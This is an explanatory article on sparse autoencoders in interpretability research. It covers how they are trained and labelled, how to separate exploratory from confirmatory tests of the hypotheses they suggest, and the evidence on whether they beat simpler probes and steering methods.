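# Exploratory and confirmatory analysis with sparse autoencoders: how to test the hypotheses they generate and judge the tool by the result

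## Sparse autoencoders, hypotheses, and two kinds of analysis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. These numbers hold much information about the text's meaning, but individual numbers are hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites each list as a combination of a few units from a large set. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as protest or climate change, and since about 2023 researchers have used them to study both language models and collections of text. Such a unit can suggest a hypothesis, for example that a certain kind of headline gets more clicks or that a model plans its rhymes ahead. The data that suggested the hypothesis are a poor test of whether it is true.

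### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first turned to SAEs because neurons were hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) starts from the observation that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of activations. This can work only if few concepts are present at once. SAEs are meant to recover these directions.

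Let $x$ be an activation vector of $D$ numbers, and let the SAE have $M$ units, where $M$ can be larger than $D$. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, the computation is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

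The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input and gives each of the $M$ units a score; TopK then keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active unit's direction by its score and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the input. The third line is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the input and $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make that distance small over many inputs. No one specifies in advance which concepts the units should represent. In what follows, a feature is one of the $M$ units together with its direction.

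As a toy example, suppose an SAE has three features for activations of only two numbers, and only one feature may be active at a time. The features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder scores an input by its dot product with each direction, and the offset is zero. The input (1, 2) scores 1, 2 and 2.2. TopK keeps the third feature, and the decoder multiplies its score by (0.6, 0.8) to return (1.32, 1.76). The loss is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. With the second feature alone, the SAE would return (0, 2) and the loss would be 1. The third direction is therefore useful for inputs like this one, even though the space has only two dimensions, provided that the SAE does not have to use all three directions at once.

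Cunningham and colleagues added a penalty to the loss instead of using a TopK step. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations and pushes most of them to zero, whereas TopK lets the researcher set the number of active features directly.

SAEs vary widely in size. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two much smaller SAEs for a collection of news headlines, one with 256 features, eight active at a time, and one with 32 features, four active. They trained these on text embeddings, where a single vector (here of 1,536 numbers) represents a whole text. An SAE's size affects which hypotheses it can generate. On restaurant reviews, they explain, an SAE with 16 features might have one that fires whenever a review mentions price, while an SAE with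 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. Some features are wasted because they stop firing during training and never fire again. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this happened to up to 90% of features without countermeasures, but to only 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

The original motive for SAEs is now in dispute. Earlier work mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to a model's output, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study networks without untangling them first. If they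 are right, SAEs are less necessary for understanding a network than people thought, and plain neurons are a more serious alternative as a source of hypotheses about models. This would not refute the hypotheses SAEs suggest, because the truth of a claim about headlines and clicks, for example, does not depend on superposition.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features identified only by number. Each feature gets its label, a short description in words, after training. A language model usually writes the labels because there may be millions of features.

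Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 short excerpts on which it was active, with the active words marked, and asked what the excerpts had in common. The answer became the feature's label. Labelling alone would cost about $200 per million features. To check each label, they gave it to a language model with a mixture of excerpts and asked which ones activate the feature. This check measures label fidelity, meaning how well the presence of the labelled concept in a text matches the firing of the feature.

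Movva and colleagues showed the labelling model ten texts on which a feature fired strongly and ten on which it fired weakly, and asked for a concept present in the first group and absent from the second. For one feature that fired on headlines, the strong examples included a story of people who rescue a hurt dog and find "A Big Surprise", and another about a little girl who "stunned" people around the world. The weak examples included a headline about an inspiring bike ride and one about cable packages. The resulting label was "mentions being surprised or shocked". The researchers generated three candidate labels per feature, had another model mark which of 200 texts contained each candidate concept, and kept the label that agreed best with the feature's firing.

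The label depends on which texts are used to write it. Weakly activating texts serve as hard negatives, which push the label towards precision. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the same step with texts on which the feature does not fire at all. Using only the strongest examples tends to give labels that are too narrow. Movva and colleagues warn that, on Wikipedia articles, a feature that fires on European leaders in general may be labelled "articles about Napoleon". Paulo and colleagues found that examples drawn evenly from the whole range of activation can lead to labels too broad to mean much.

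A faulty label can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because the scoring method gave little weight to the other places where the word occurs and the feature does not activate. Some features may also have no good label. Cunningham and colleagues scored labels on a scale where 1 would mean that the label predicted the activations perfectly. Among the first five features in one of their SAEs, one labelled as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and another, labelled "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

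Labelling has improved since. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, designs texts to test them, and revises them based on which texts make the feature fire. But a reader who looks up a feature on Neuronpedia, a public platform for SAE features, may well find an older kind of label. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini writes the default labels there, though labels from stronger models are available for some features. It is safest to treat any label as a guess until someone has checked it.

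### From a feature to a hypothesis

Even a perfect label, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", only describes a feature. A hypothesis is a claim about the world that could be false, and it specifies a concept, an outcome, a direction and a population.

For the headline feature, the missing parts came from the data. Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing articles, had run thousands of experiments in which visitors were randomly shown one of several headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues took pairs of these headlines and computed the difference in each feature's activation between the two. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero, to predict which headline got the higher click rate, and tuned it until only 20 features had nonzero coefficients. The surprise feature was one of them, and its coefficient was positive. Together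 with the feature's label, this suggests that of two Upworthy headlines for the same article, the one that mentions being surprised or shocked tends to get more clicks.

That sentence contains no SAE. Anyone can read a fresh set of headlines, mark those that mention surprise or shock, and compare the clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, make much of this point: once the concept has words, a researcher can annotate the data for it directly, and "the activations are no longer needed". If the feature missed half the surprising headlines, or fired on some dull ones, the annotation would expose the problem before it did much harm. (This particular hypothesis, in slightly different words, held up on headlines that Movva and colleagues had set aside.)

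Hypotheses about a model have the same parts. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "it", and the second would end in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. This suggests that the model selects a rhyme before it starts the line. Reading more text would not be enough to test this, so Lindsey and colleagues used interventions, which are deliberate changes to the model's activations, to see what happened to the output.

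### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Analysis is exploratory when the analyst uses the data to find out what to ask. It is confirmatory when the analyst fixes a question and a test beforehand, then applies them to data that suggested neither. The distinction does not depend on how careful the analyst is. Someone who spends a month on the headline features, reading hundreds of examples and throwing out every doubtful label, is still exploring. A student who spends five minutes testing the surprise hypothesis on new headlines with one pre-written test is doing confirmatory analysis, though perhaps badly. The statistician John Tukey made exploration a discipline in its own right, and it is not inferior to confirmation.

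An analyst can use a single collection of data both to generate hypotheses and to test them by dividing it first. Movva and colleagues trained their headline SAEs and selected features on about 8,800 pairs, used another 1,000 to choose settings, and kept 4,400 for the test. Those 4,400 are held-out data, meaning that no step that produced or selected the hypothesis used them. Using the same rows for both purposes makes the test unreliable, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

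Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, a common size usually written as "16k", and none of them is related to the outcome. We test each feature for a relation with the outcome and count it as a pass if p is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no relation, so on average 5% of these unrelated features will pass, or about 819. If some features tend to fire together, the count varies more from one dataset to the next, but the average stays the same.

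Suppose we now keep the 20 strongest results. They will not look marginal, because among 16,384 p-values drawn from pure noise, the twentieth-smallest lies near 0.001 and the smallest near 0.00006. If we repeat the tests on the same data, all 20 will pass again because they were selected for passing. On fresh data, each has a 5% chance of passing, so we expect about one of the 20 to pass. If the 20 tests are independent, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that none passes and about an 8% chance that three or more do.

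An accurate label doesn't show that a feature affects clicks. A feature can fire only on cats, and be labeled accurately, when cats make no difference to clicks. All 20 empty features might have clear labels, and a reader could think up a plausible reason for most of their apparent effects.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) retells a well-known example of this problem from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested a great many spots and deliberately had not corrected for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false findings. Such a correction can partly substitute for fresh data, but only if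 it covers everything the analyst tried. Méloux and colleagues also warn that SAEs, like several other interpretability methods, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Unlike the all-empty case, most datasets presumably have some features that are related to the outcome. Suppose that 100 of the 16,384 features are related to it and that the test detects each with probability 0.8. The first round then passes about 80 real features and 814 empty ones, so 9% of the passes are real. If all 894 are tested the same way on a second dataset of the same size, about 64 real features and 41 empty ones pass again, so 61% of the remaining features are real. Exploration was useful in this example because it cut 16,384 candidates to 894 and kept most of the real ones, though it did not show which of the 894 were real.

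*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) places SAEs among the hypothesis generators now spreading through economics and computer science, and it therefore pairs large-scale generation with large-scale testing. The usual scores for an SAE measure neither how well it generates hypotheses nor how well they survive testing. Reconstruction loss can mislead badly. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could rebuild every activation perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Label scores come closer to what a user wants, but the 20 empty features could all have high label scores. If the tool produces a list of candidate hypotheses, an unknown share of them false, should we judge it by how many hold up on fresh data, and compared with what other way of getting a list?

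## How to explore: the tradition of exploratory data analysis

John Tukey spent much of his career arguing that statisticians should learn to explore data well and not be ashamed of it. In *The Future of Data Analysis*, Tukey (1962) complained that the field put its effort into finding the best procedure for problems that someone had already made precise. He preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one. He also accepted that an analyst who works this way will be wrong moderately often.

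These errors do little harm if everyone accepts, as Tukey wrote, that "indications are not to be judged as if they were conclusions". Tukey observed that physicists were used to "praying over" their data. They looked at the same numbers from many sides and treated whatever they found as something to test in another experiment. He wanted other fields to have the same freedom, in addition to their preplanned analyses.

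In one of his worked examples of an indication, Tukey had fifteen averages, one for each column of a table. He divided each average's distance from the middle by the distance expected for its rank in a sample from a bell curve, and picked out the averages whose ratio was at least about twice the typical one. He marked column 4 for "special attention" and columns 8 and 12 for "some special attention", and called the other twelve "undistinguished". He chose the cut-off of two by judgement, and it had no error rate. He took the noise in the measurements into account only afterwards, and column 4 was then the only strong indication left. Someone browsing SAE features could reasonably finish with a list graded in this way.

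### The detective and the judge

The first chapter of Tukey's 1977 textbook *Exploratory Data Analysis* opens by calling exploration "detective work", as Friendly (2022) recalls in *Rememberances of Things EDA*. The comparison extends to the courtroom, where the judge and jury decide how strong the detective's evidence is. Without a detective, they have nothing to consider. A detective who never follows a false lead is probably following too few leads, but a judge should not change the rules after hearing the witnesses.

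Tukey (1980), in *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, argued that exploration has to come first because ideas come from earlier exploration more often than from "lightning strokes", and because finding the question often matters more than finding the answer. In a 1993 lecture, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, he added that truly confirmatory work requires formulating the question clearly before collecting, or at least extracting, the data. Even a clinical trial with one planned test should have an exploratory analysis alongside it to look for suggestions for the next trial.

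An example from the same lecture shows how exploring data can lead to a question. Plotted as dots, New York City's yearly precipitation from 1872 to 1958 looks like a mess. After Tukey smoothed the series, it seemed to contain wetter and drier periods, each about a decade long. He remarked that people who had seen the smoothed curve might have done more to protect the city from the low rainfall of the 1960s. He may have been right, but smoothing produces slow waves even from pure noise. The curve alone could not show that the dry periods were more than luck, though it gave the city's engineers a good reason to ask whether they were.

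The statistician Peter Huber, whom Friendly quotes, thought that the 1977 book stressed exploration too much and neglected its interplay with modelling. He also worried that modern data sets are now so massive that analysts can no longer explore them and instead leave the job to "blind batch processing". The same worry applies to SAEs, because nobody carefully reads 16,384 labels, let alone 16 million, and in practice a program decides which labels a person sees.

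### When no second sample exists

Tukey used the term "uncomfortable science" for cases where an analyst has found a pattern in a limited body of data and cannot get more data from the same source to test it.

The usual example is Bode's law, also called the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule is

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

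where $n$ is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on, and Mercury gets 0.4 alone. The rule fits the planets known at the time closely, which is no surprise, because astronomers arrived at it by trying rules until one fitted. Only a few bodies were left to test it on. Uranus, discovered in 1781, lies at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6. Ceres, the largest asteroid, lies at 2.8, exactly where the rule has a gap to fill. Then Neptune turned up at 30.1 instead of 38.8. Two hits and a miss leave a reader about as uncertain as before, and the Solar System has no more large planets to offer. Tukey's textbook has a warning that fits the case: even after seeing a very good fit, "we dare not believe that we have found a natural law".

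Planets around other stars eventually provided a second sample. Bovaird and Lineweaver had used a general form of the rule to predict 97 undiscovered planets in 56 systems. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for them in three and a half years of data from the Kepler space telescope and found five candidates near the predicted periods. They called the rule's predictive power questionable, but noted that some of the missing planets may be too small to detect or may never pass in front of their star as Kepler sees it. Five out of 97 is a poor hit rate, but it partly reflects the limits of what Kepler could detect.

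Some astronomers still defend the rule. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) examines 27 systems with at least five known planets. It reports that planets in other systems follow a similar pattern and takes this as a sign that the rule is more than coincidence. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because fitting a spacing rule to planets already found is again exploration.

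### Comparing a pattern with noise

An analyst without fresh data can at least ask what the same search would have found if the data contained no real pattern. In *Exploratory Data Analysis for Complex Models*, Gelman (2004) bases his account of exploration on this question. He argues that a graph is informative because viewers compare it with what some model would lead them to expect, even if they never write the model down. For example, someone surprised by a curve in a plot of residuals (the errors left after fitting a model) was expecting a shapeless cloud.

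The comparison becomes explicit when the analyst simulates data from the model, draws the same graph for each simulated set, and sees whether the real one stands out. If a single number $T$ can summarise the graph, the check is

$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the real data and $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a data set simulated from the model.

In an invented example, a feature fires on exactly one of the two headlines in 200 pairs, and the headline with the feature got more clicks in 120 of them. The implicit model is a coin toss, under which 120 or more wins out of 200 has a probability of about 0.003. But the SAE has 256 features, and if none of them mattered and each had 200 such pairs, one or two would still look this lopsided in one direction or the other. A single series of coin tosses is the right comparison for a feature chosen in advance, but the best of 256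 features should be compared with the best of 256 series.

Buja, Cook and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), turned the comparison into a visual test modelled on the police line-up. The analyst hides the plot of the real data among plots of data simulated without any structure, and a viewer who has not seen the real plot tries to pick it out. With 20 plots, a viewer who is only guessing succeeds one time in 20, which gives a 5% significance level. If two of five viewers pick the real plot, the probability of at least that many successes by guessing is about 0.02. This calculation treats the viewers as independent, which is not quite true because they all see the same noise plots. In a second exercise, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, the analyst looks only at noise plots for a while before seeing the real one, to get used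 to the patterns that chance produces.

*Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) presents six maps of Texas that show cancer deaths by county, with darker shading where there are more. One map uses real data, and the other five use simulated data with no relationship between neighbouring counties. According to the paper, a reader who spots the real map has provided formal statistical evidence of a spatial pattern. One reader's correct choice is rather weak evidence, because a guess would be right one time in six. Two readers who choose independently and both get it right provide much stronger evidence, because two guesses would both be right only one time in 36.

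A line-up can mislead when the analyst has searched many features and picked the most extreme one. Suppose the analyst takes the 120-out-of-200 feature and hides its chart among 19 charts of the same feature with the clicks shuffled. The real chart will stand out about 95% of the time, whether or not the feature matters, because the analyst chose it for being extreme. To make the line-up fair, the analyst should repeat the whole search on each shuffled data set and show the best feature from each.

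*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people go wrong without such checks. The researchers gave people an interactive charting tool and synthetic data sets, and asked them to report any insights they came across. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew which relationships were real. More than 60% of the reported insights were false. That figure depends on how many real relationships the researchers had put in, so we can't assume the same rate for SAEs. But the task resembled feature browsing, in that people took many quick looks and reported whatever seemed interesting.

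The researchers then compared two remedies. The first tested the insights on a separate validation data set. The second reused the original data but corrected for every comparison a participant had made by eye, including those that had led to no insight. The second did about as well as the first, but it only works if someone knows what the participant looked at and passed over.

### The dispute over the dividing line

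Some statisticians think that the line between exploration and confirmation was never sound. In a blog post titled *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, Gelman (2025) argues that both are ways of checking a model against data, although people associate confirmation with p-values and exploration with graphs.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) make a more formal case in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform*. They dispute the rule that an analyst must never use the same data twice, showing that doing so can be valid if the second step takes proper account of the first. In the shuffled search, for example, an analyst selects the best of 256 features and judges it against the best of 256 in each of a thousand shuffled data sets. The analyst has used one data set both to find the hypothesis and to test it, but the p-value is still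 valid, provided that the shuffling is right for the data and nothing else influenced the choice.

Gelman's 2022 blog post *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* quotes Rubin and Donkin, who define confirmatory tests as "planned tests of ante hoc hypotheses" and exploratory tests as "unplanned tests of post hoc hypotheses". They argue that exploratory tests can sometimes be more compelling than confirmatory ones. A planned test may rest on an assumption that the data violate, and an analyst who notices this and switches to a better test has improved the evidence.

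Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, concede part of this but keep the distinction. They describe a continuum from "pure" exploration to "strict" confirmation and ask researchers to report where on it their work lies. Researchers who are exploring keep their choices open to avoid missing anything, and they accept false positives as a result. Those confirming a hypothesis give up most of that freedom to weed out the false positives. Problems arise when readers cannot tell which kind of work they are reading. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 biostatistics articles that study statistical methods, and judged most such work to be exploratory, though some of it is presented as confirmatory.

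Devezer and colleagues are right about the principle, but it is of limited help with SAEs because their argument applies only to searches that the analyst can describe completely. A program that ranks 256 features is such a search, and it can be rerun repeatedly on shuffled data. But an analyst who spends an afternoon browsing might read a label, recall something about advertising, look at three related features, drop two because they seem dull, and then decide that only political headlines are interesting. Nobody can rerun that process on a thousand shuffled data sets. Testing the candidate on fresh data avoids the problem. A good record of the browsing only reduces it, but lets others see how much searching preceded the candidate.

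### A procedure for browsing features

In *Thinking more seriously about the design of exploratory studies* (2016), Gelman argues that exploratory studies deserve the same attention to design that observational studies now get. Textbooks once gave no advice on designing observational studies because experiments were supposed to be better. Gelman describes how that changed once statisticians accepted that people would do observational studies anyway. The procedure below is one way to design the browsing of SAE features. It combines Tukey's indications with the line-up and with the accounting that Zgraggen and colleagues found useful.

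Before opening the feature list, the analyst sets aside the data meant for confirmation and writes down the broad question, the SAE, the data set and a limit on the time or the number of features. The analyst then logs every search, including those that turn up nothing useful. Here is an invented log for the 256-feature headline SAE:

| Step | Search | Features read | Kept | Dropped, with reason |
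|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 256 features, sorted by link with clicks | 40 | 12 | 17 unclear labels; 11 fire on too few headlines |
| 2 | Labels that contain "question" | 5 | 1 | 4 show no link with clicks |
| 3 | The 12 from step 1, political headlines only | 12 | 2 | 10 have too few headlines left |
| 4 | Features that often fire with the surprise feature | 8 | 0 | 8 near-duplicates |

The first row counts as 256 comparisons, although the analyst read only 40 features, because the sorting used all 256. Step 3 adds 12 more, since clicks on political headlines are a different outcome from clicks on all headlines. Steps 2 and 4 add none, because step 1 had already compared those features with the same clicks. Without the log, the analyst might later present one of the two political candidates as the only one tried. People do this innocently. Lange and colleagues note that hindsight can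 lead researchers to believe they had expected a result all along.

The line-up comes next, ideally before the analyst favors any candidate. For the headline data, a program randomly chooses which headline in each pair counts as the winner. This leaves the texts unchanged but breaks any link between features and clicks. The program then repeats the search from step 1 on the shuffled outcome and takes the top 20 features. It prints a card for each of these and for each of the 20 best real candidates, all in the same format, with a label, some example headlines and a chart of the clicks. It then mixes the 40 cards and stores a key showing which are real. If the hypothesis concerns a model and there is no outcome such as clicks, the program can shuffle whatever the search compared, such as which prompts belong to which of two groups.

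The analyst ranks the cards before looking at the key. Suppose they mark ten as most promising. If they can't tell real candidates from shuffled ones, about five of the ten will be shuffled. If only one is, the ranking reflects some real difference between the two. If empty real candidates appeal to the analyst as often as shuffled ones do, perhaps one of the nine real candidates is empty too. This estimate is very rough with numbers this small, but it may still surprise the analyst in a useful way.

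Ranking the cards once with the charts covered is a useful reminder that an empty feature can have a clear label. Testing the SAE itself requires other controls, such as SAEs with random weights.

When the time or the feature limit runs out, the analyst stops and writes up a ranked list. The list can use Tukey's three tiers: special attention, some attention and undistinguished. For each candidate, the analyst records the feature's number, the hypothesis in words, the log entries that led to it and the number of comparisons behind it. The analyst can write that surprise is the first thing to test, but should not claim that surprise raises clicks.

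### Generated text and single training runs

For many hypotheses about language models, the science is not uncomfortable in Tukey's sense, because researchers can easily meet his demand for data gathered after the question. If a feature seems to fire whenever a user asks for medical advice, a researcher can write or generate a thousand new requests the same afternoon and check whether the feature fires on them. The new texts must differ from the old ones in more than wording, however. A language model that receives the same instructions every time tends to write the same few kinds of request, so a test on its output provides little evidence about what real users type.

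Hypotheses about people are harder to test. A model can produce any number of new headlines, but no one can measure how the original Upworthy readers would have responded to them. The archive is large enough to divide into one part for exploring and another for testing, but no one can add to it. A new experiment on another website would test a slightly different claim, about other readers in another year.

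Bode's law is the closer parallel for claims about how training shaped a model. Suppose someone notices that a feature for deception appears soon after a certain kind of data enters the training mix, and concludes that the data caused it. The evidence comes from a single training run. Testing the finished model on a million more prompts would measure it more precisely but would not add another run, just as better measurements of Jupiter's orbit do not add a planet. Copies of the model saved during the run do not help much, since they all share one history. Interventions on the finished model can show what the feature does now, but not why training produced it.

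Researchers can sometimes train several small models with and without the suspect data. These models serve the same purpose as the planets around other stars and present the same difficulty. If the feature doesn't appear, the hypothesis may be false, or the models may be too small to form the feature. In his 1993 lecture, Tukey acknowledged that exploration may be all there is in fields where nobody can collect data to answer a question. A claim about a single large training run is often in that position, and it should stay on the list as an indication until someone can afford another run.

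## Deciding what to judge the tool on: discovery or known tasks

In early 2025, several studies found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting a given concept in text or making a model write about it, and Google DeepMind cut back its research on them. Movva and colleagues' hypotheses about headlines and Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming came out in the same months. Peng and colleagues argue that the good and bad results do not conflict, because they come from different kinds of task. If so, an SAE can do badly on many of the usual benchmarks and still be a good source of hypotheses.

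### The argument for judging SAEs on discovery

Peng and colleagues sort tasks by the role that the concept plays. A researcher who wants to detect mentions of dogs has to start with the concept of dogs, so the concept is an input. Someone who asks what makes headlines popular does not have the concept yet and hopes to get it as an output. The argument has four steps:

1. In the studies where SAEs did badly, the concept was an input.
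2. A method can handle supplied concepts badly and still be good at finding new ones.
3. In the studies where SAEs did well, the concept was an output.
4. Researchers should therefore judge SAEs on discovery.

The last step goes slightly beyond the paper, which gives advice on what to use SAEs for but does not propose a way to score them. "Unknown" here means only that the researchers could not have said beforehand that surprise, a familiar concept, was the answer to their question about clicks.

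Peng and colleagues support the second step by explaining why SAEs might do worse than other methods when the concept is given in advance. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a classifier that uses only the SAE's features has less information than one that uses the activations themselves. Asking is also a hard method to beat for making a model write about a concept, because developers train language models to follow instructions. But an SAE supplies candidate concepts without anyone naming them, while someone has to think of dogs before training a classifier for them.

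They have also softened the claim. In its 2025 title, which still appears in the reference list of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the paper advised using SAEs "not to act on known concepts". The version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning drops those words from the title and says in the text that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too.

### What the negative studies measured

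*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on probing. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For the SAE probes, they picked the features (up to 128) whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with ones that used the raw activations.

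To make the comparison fair, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured the chosen method on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With SAE probes included, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower test performance because a method sometimes does best on the validation data by luck. SAE probes brought no consistent benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts.

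In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods of detecting concepts in text, using 500 concepts for each of four model layers. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The best method, which uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups of texts as a direction, scored 0.942. The SAE features scored 0.695.

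The SAE's score depends heavily on the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used 144 example texts per concept to choose the best feature, the score rose to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the SAE still has no clear advantage over simpler methods.

They also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations or its prompt so that its answers include a concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, and amplifying the SAE feature averaged 0.165. Choosing features with the example texts did not help this time.

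Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the steering result. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag each post with its topics. They looked for features that fired on posts with a given tag, then used that tag as the feature's label instead of the one from Neuronpedia. With the best-matching features, steering came close to the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. Prompting also did better with these tags than with Neuronpedia labels, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Still, the study suggests that some features do affect what a model writes but had been overlooked because of bad labels.

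At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task with an obvious use, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new prompts disguised with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Single SAE features did much worse, and a probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

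Based on the published failures and its own results, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. It also guessed that the field had invested too much in this research. But it kept SAEs as a tool and was "particularly excited" about using them to explore mysterious failures in models, so in practice it already treated discovery differently from detection.

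### A discovery task among the negative results

The negative studies dealt mostly with concepts named in advance, but in one of them Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for faults in datasets. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature told the two apart fairly well (AUC 0.82) even though it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers looked at the endings of the texts and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This was a discovery, because nobody had named punctuation beforehand.

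They then got the same result without an SAE. They trained an ordinary probe to separate the two kinds of text, ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other writing and found that its strongest responses were again on punctuation. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same project, the team says that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers worked hard on a baseline, and then the advantage disappeared.

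The comparison may make the baseline look better than it is, however, because the researchers already knew about the punctuation when they looked at the probe's strongest responses. Someone who did not know might have seen nothing odd in the same list. Smith and colleagues similarly noticed, through a question-mark feature, that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They doubt that they would have caught this with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data, though they accept that Kantamneni and colleagues' method can give similar results. Settling the matter would require giving the SAE to one analyst and the probe to another, without telling either what is wrong with the data.

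Kantamneni and colleagues mention another advantage of SAEs, which they did not test. A probe trained to separate two groups gives one direction, which may mix several differences, while an SAE can list the differences separately. This would matter more in a dataset with ten small faults than in a dataset with one large fault.

### Whether poor probes mean poor concepts

The more serious objection is that probing might reveal a defect that also hinders discovery. If an SAE has no good feature for harmful intent, an analyst who browses its features to learn why a model refuses requests may never come across the idea.

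Neel Nanda, a senior author of both the probing study and the DeepMind post, argued about this on social media with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Marks later copied the exchange into the comments under the DeepMind post. Nanda explained that people had originally hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break a model's activity down completely. The probing work tested the last two hopes. Nanda thought a complete and crisp set of concepts should have worked better than the SAEs did.

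Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect SAE, with every concept in its own feature and nothing missing, might not give probes that generalise better to new kinds of text. In Marks's view, the experiments tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Marks added that when an ordinary classifier beats an SAE probe, people should usually become less optimistic about interpretability in general, not only about SAEs.

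Nanda replied that the size of the gap still mattered. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, but a wide one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because the SAEs were bad or because the model has no such concept. Smith and colleagues move toward Marks's view, writing that they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

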